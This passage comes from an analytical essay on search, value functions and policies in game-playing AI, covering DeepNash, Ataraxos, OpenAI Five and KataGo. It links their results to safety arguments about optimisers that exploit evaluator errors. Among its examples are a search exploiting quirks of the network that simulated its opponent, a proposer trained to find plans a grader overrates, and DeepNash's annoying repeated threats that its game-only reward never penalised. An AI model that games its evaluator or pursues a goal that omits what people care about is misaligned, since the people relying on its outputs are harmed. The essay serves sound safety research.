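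DeepMind's DeepNash plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the opponent's flag. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, decided against search because existing methods could not handle so many possible hidden arrangements. Their training method penalizes the policy for moving away from a reference policy. Once the policy settles, it becomes the new reference. Repeating this brings the policy close to a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website and ranked third there.

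DeepNash's value head has a small role during play as well. For each move a that the policy might choose in situation x, the program looks two moves ahead and calculates an optimistic value:

upper(x, a) = max over hidden arrangements h of [ min over safe replies a′ of v(after a and a′, given h) ]

Here v is the value head's estimate, and safe replies are opponent moves that cannot lose a piece. If this optimistic value is more than 0.05 below the value of the current situation, the program rules the move out as a blunder, as long as the policy offers an alternative. The check affected fewer than 1.5 percent of turns on Gravon. The check never selects the move with the highest value, so overrating a move can only keep it from being ruled out.

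These three programs reached a high level without searching before each move, but none of the teams measured how much search would have added. Vinyals and colleagues mention that imperfect models make search difficult in StarCraft, and Perolat and colleagues considered it intractable in Stratego. A defender of the prediction can reply that developers left search out because it was impractical, and would add it once it became practical.

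Some later results still came from training a policy alone. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a transformer policy for a real-time strategy game with hidden information for seven days on four GPUs. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. However, another team found a practical search method for Stratego.

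### Search returns to Stratego

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, built a Stratego program called Ataraxos. Its policy and value network learned from 163 million games against itself, without search. A second network learned to predict the opponent's hidden pieces. When Ataraxos chooses a move, it goes through four steps:

1. The second network generates likely arrangements of the hidden pieces.
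2. From these arrangements, the program tries candidate moves and plays on for up to 40 moves, with the policy choosing for both sides.
3. It averages the value estimates of the positions it reaches, which gives each candidate move an estimated value.
4. It shifts the policy's probabilities toward the moves with higher estimates, then draws its move from the new probabilities.

Ataraxos played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, and won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. Only Niemeijer could adapt from game to game. Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

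DeepNash had never reached this level. Sokota and colleagues point out that most of Gravon's players had left by 2022, so DeepNash's opponents there were far from the best. In demonstration games at the 2023 world championship, it lost to most of the top-ranked players it faced, including Niemeijer.

It would be easy to credit search for the difference between the two programs. But the ratings of Ataraxos with different settings suggest otherwise:

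| Setting | Seconds per move | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.004 | 2,095 |
| 200 playouts, 10 moves deep | 0.26 | 2,169 |
| 1,000 playouts, 10 moves deep | 0.46 | 2,189 |
| 200 playouts, 40 moves deep | 0.50 | 2,189 |
| 1,000 playouts, 40 moves deep (used against Niemeijer) | 1.26 | 2,218 |

(A playout here is a line of play continued from a candidate move, rather than one pass down an MCTS tree.)

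The full search added 123 rating points and took about 300 times as long per move. A 123-point lead gives an expected score of 67 percent against the same network without search. Ataraxos scored 85 percent against Niemeijer, which implies a lead of about 300 points. Without the 123 points from search, its expected score would still have been about 74 percent. This estimate is rough because the match was short and the randomness of good Stratego play compresses rating differences.

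Raw policies also play well in other games. In Barrage, a smaller version of Stratego with eight pieces on each side, a policy without search won 50-game series against three of the world's four top-ranked players. It scored 55 percent against Niemeijer, who was ranked first, and the version with search later scored 67 percent against him. In the Chinese card game *dou dizhu*, the raw policy beat the previous best program by an average of 0.152 points per deal, and search raised the margin to 0.199.

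Developers did add search once they found a practical method, as predicted. But most of the improvement over earlier programs seems to have come from better training, and search added much less strength than it does in Go or chess. Search may have added less partly because this method performs the equivalent of one extra training step on the current decision, which limits how much it can gain. Sokota and colleagues expect that a more sophisticated method could keep improving with more computation.

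Developers also weigh strength against computation and delay. OpenAI Five had about 0.13 seconds between actions, a tenth of the time Ataraxos took for a move. According to the calculation based on Hex, a service that makes enough decisions can save computation by training longer and searching less. Developers therefore keep what adds strength only when the gain is worth the extra computation on every decision.

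### Whether the evaluation stays separate

AlphaGo Zero, OpenAI Five and DeepNash all have separate policy and value outputs on a shared network body. This is enough separation for a search, which needs a value for any position it reaches, however the network computes it. But deleting the value head to try to make a system safer would leave most of the computation behind the value estimate in place, because the policy head uses the same body.

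A policy trained on search results can also inherit the value function's mistakes. In the earlier two-move example, if the value head overrates a losing move B, the search chooses B and the policy head learns to play it. The program will then play B even without the search or the value head. Results of actual games should eventually correct the value head, but only if such positions come up often enough in training. This may have happened in KataGo, whose raw policy passed too early in positions that its value head also misjudged, although the policy could have learned the mistake in another way.

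A system without a value function may therefore still have a value function's errors, but it has fewer ways to run into new ones. A raw policy repeats preferences it learned in training or extends them to similar situations, whereas a search can reach a situation that never came up in training, get a far too optimistic estimate there, and choose its next action because of it.

Language-model agents, which call a language model repeatedly to make plans and carry them out, make the distinction even less clear. *Language agents reduce the risk of existential catastrophe* argues that such agents are safer because they pursue goals written in ordinary language and stored where people can read them. These agents don't need a value function that turns a situation into a number.

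The agent can still rank its options. A developer can have the model write ten plans and then ask the same model, or a second one, which plan best meets the goal. If one model does both, nothing corresponds to a separate value head. The agent still picks the highest-rated plan, and that is enough for Yudkowsky's argument to apply. Writing the goal in plain language lets people check what the agent is supposed to do, but it does not show them which plans the model will mistakenly rate highly.

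### What games provide and other tasks lack

A chess program can calculate exactly which position follows each move. In most practical tasks, a search would need a learned model to predict what happens next. That model, like MuZero's, would probably be least accurate for the unfamiliar plans that a search might otherwise discover.

Search can still help when its model is inaccurate. Sokota and colleagues tested Ataraxos with much worse guesses about the opponent's pieces, which assumed that the opponent moves at random. Its rating fell from 2,218 to 2,148, so the gain from search shrank from 123 points to 53. The two ratings are each uncertain by about 40 points, so the size of the loss is very approximate.

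Games are also fast to simulate. The Ataraxos team wrote a simulator that processes millions of moves per second, which made it possible to train on 163 million games and to run a search before every move. If each step of a task took one second and the agent could try only one at a time, a single search with 1,000 playouts of 40 steps would take about 11 hours. The agent also can't undo some real actions, such as sending an email, after trying them. Sokota and colleagues claim only that their approach is practical for problems where people can build fast, accurate simulators.

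A language model can predict the consequences of an action much faster than they would happen. This removes the delay, but accuracy becomes a problem again because the search then chooses actions by their predicted results, which may be wrong.

The most serious difference is probably the lack of a certain final score. A commenter on Christiano's post observed that someone eventually wins every simulated game of Go, even a badly played one, and that this keeps the policy grounded in real outcomes. Actual results also let KataGo's search correct its early passes. When a task has no certain final score, looking further ahead replaces one estimate with another, and if both come from the same evaluator, they may contain the same mistake.

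Even a game with a clear winner may not give a learning program enough information. A match of Dota 2 lasts about 20,000 steps for OpenAI Five, and Berner and colleagues wrote a reward function that counted events such as collecting resources and heroes dying, as well as the final result. They found these extra signals important for training. The reward function worked well, but it trained the program to maximize their idea of good play as well as to win.

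Some work outside games has similar advantages. Automatic tests can check code, and a proof checker can accept or reject each step of a mathematical proof. Search should be especially useful for these tasks, and the tests or proof checker can take the place of a neural network as the evaluator. For example, an agent can write many versions of a program and keep one that passes the tests. A proof checker leaves little room for error about whether a formal proof is valid, but software tests usually cover only part of what the user wants, so code can pass every test and still be bad.

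The results of a business plan or medical advice may take years to appear, and people may disagree about whether they were good. Developers could still build a learned evaluator for such work, and search might still find plans that the evaluator rates higher. But the gains from search in Go and chess were measured in games with exact rules and definite results, so they are a poor guide to how large that improvement would be.

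### Using a search and reaching extreme solutions

A system can search against an evaluation without ending up at an extreme solution. The Ataraxos experiments show how much depends on the way the search uses its estimates. Its final step finds the probabilities y that maximize

q · y − 0.02 · KL(y, π) − 0.002 · KL(y, u)

Here q contains the estimated value of each move, and π is the policy the network learned. The third policy, u, picks a random movable piece and then a random legal move for it. Each KL term penalizes y for departing from one of these policies. The formula closely resembles the one Grill and colleagues derived for AlphaZero's search.

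Suppose two moves are equally likely under both π and u, but the search's value estimate for one is 0.05 higher. Maximizing the formula makes that move exp(0.05 / 0.022), or about 10, times as likely as the other. Removing the term for π raises the ratio to exp(0.05 / 0.002), or about 72 billion. The program then almost always plays the move with the highest estimate, even if the trained policy gave it a very low probability.

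When Sokota and colleagues removed that term, the rating fell from 2,218 to 1,733. The new rating was 362 points below that of the network without search, which implies an expected score of 11 percent against it. They attribute the drop to the search exploiting quirks of the policy network. Because that network chose the moves for both sides in the simulated games, the search found moves that worked against its simulated opponent but failed against other opponents.

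This is better evidence than the MuZero experiments that a search can select for errors, because the only change was how strongly the program followed its estimates. Some of the drop may be specific to games with hidden information. A Stratego player has to vary its choices to avoid revealing what its pieces are, and a program that always follows the highest estimate hardly varies them.

The same result is somewhat reassuring, because unrestrained search made Ataraxos much weaker. Its developers therefore had a good reason to restrain the search even if they cared only about winning. But they would choose the amount of restraint that wins the most games, which may not be the safest amount. Raising the penalty for departing from the policy from 0.02 to 0.05 appeared to lower the rating too, to 2,160. Better estimates also justify weaker restraint. Sokota and colleagues let the search change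 the policy more than a training step would, partly because the search's estimates are more accurate.

Another objection is that an agent can use an evaluation without making a high score its goal. A doctor who compares three treatments and picks the most promising is not looking for the one most likely to fool the doctor's judgment. The danger is greater when designers train one system to propose plans and another to grade them, because training then rewards the first system for any plan that the second overrates. Improving the grader changes which plans it overrates, but training still rewards the first system for finding them.

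Choosing from a short list of sensible options reduces the risk of overrating the best-looking one but does not eliminate it. By the earlier calculation, the best-looking of three equally good treatments is overrated by 0.85 standard deviations on average, compared with 2.51 for the best of 100. The policy head gives a Go program such a short list, but a system that generates thousands of unusual plans loses much of this protection.

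The errors discussed so far come from evaluations that misjudge progress toward an agreed goal. Yudkowsky's examples mostly concern a different failure, in which the system predicts the results correctly but the goal leaves out something people care about. Go and chess are poor tests of this failure because winning is the whole goal. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes game programs that found strong strategies without human precedent, such as the unusually large bets that helped the poker program Libratus beat champions in 2017. A strange move is good if it wins the game, but a strange plan for running a hospital could score just as well on its stated goal and still be a disaster.

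DeepNash is a small example of a system whose goal left something out. It often moved a piece back and forth to threaten a weaker one, which the rules allow up to a limit. Human opponents found this annoying, and it sometimes led to a draw in a game DeepNash could have won. Its reward depended only on the result of the game, so it was not penalized for annoying an opponent. The trained policy produced the repeated threats without a tree search, and Perolat and colleagues added a rule, applied during play, to stop them.
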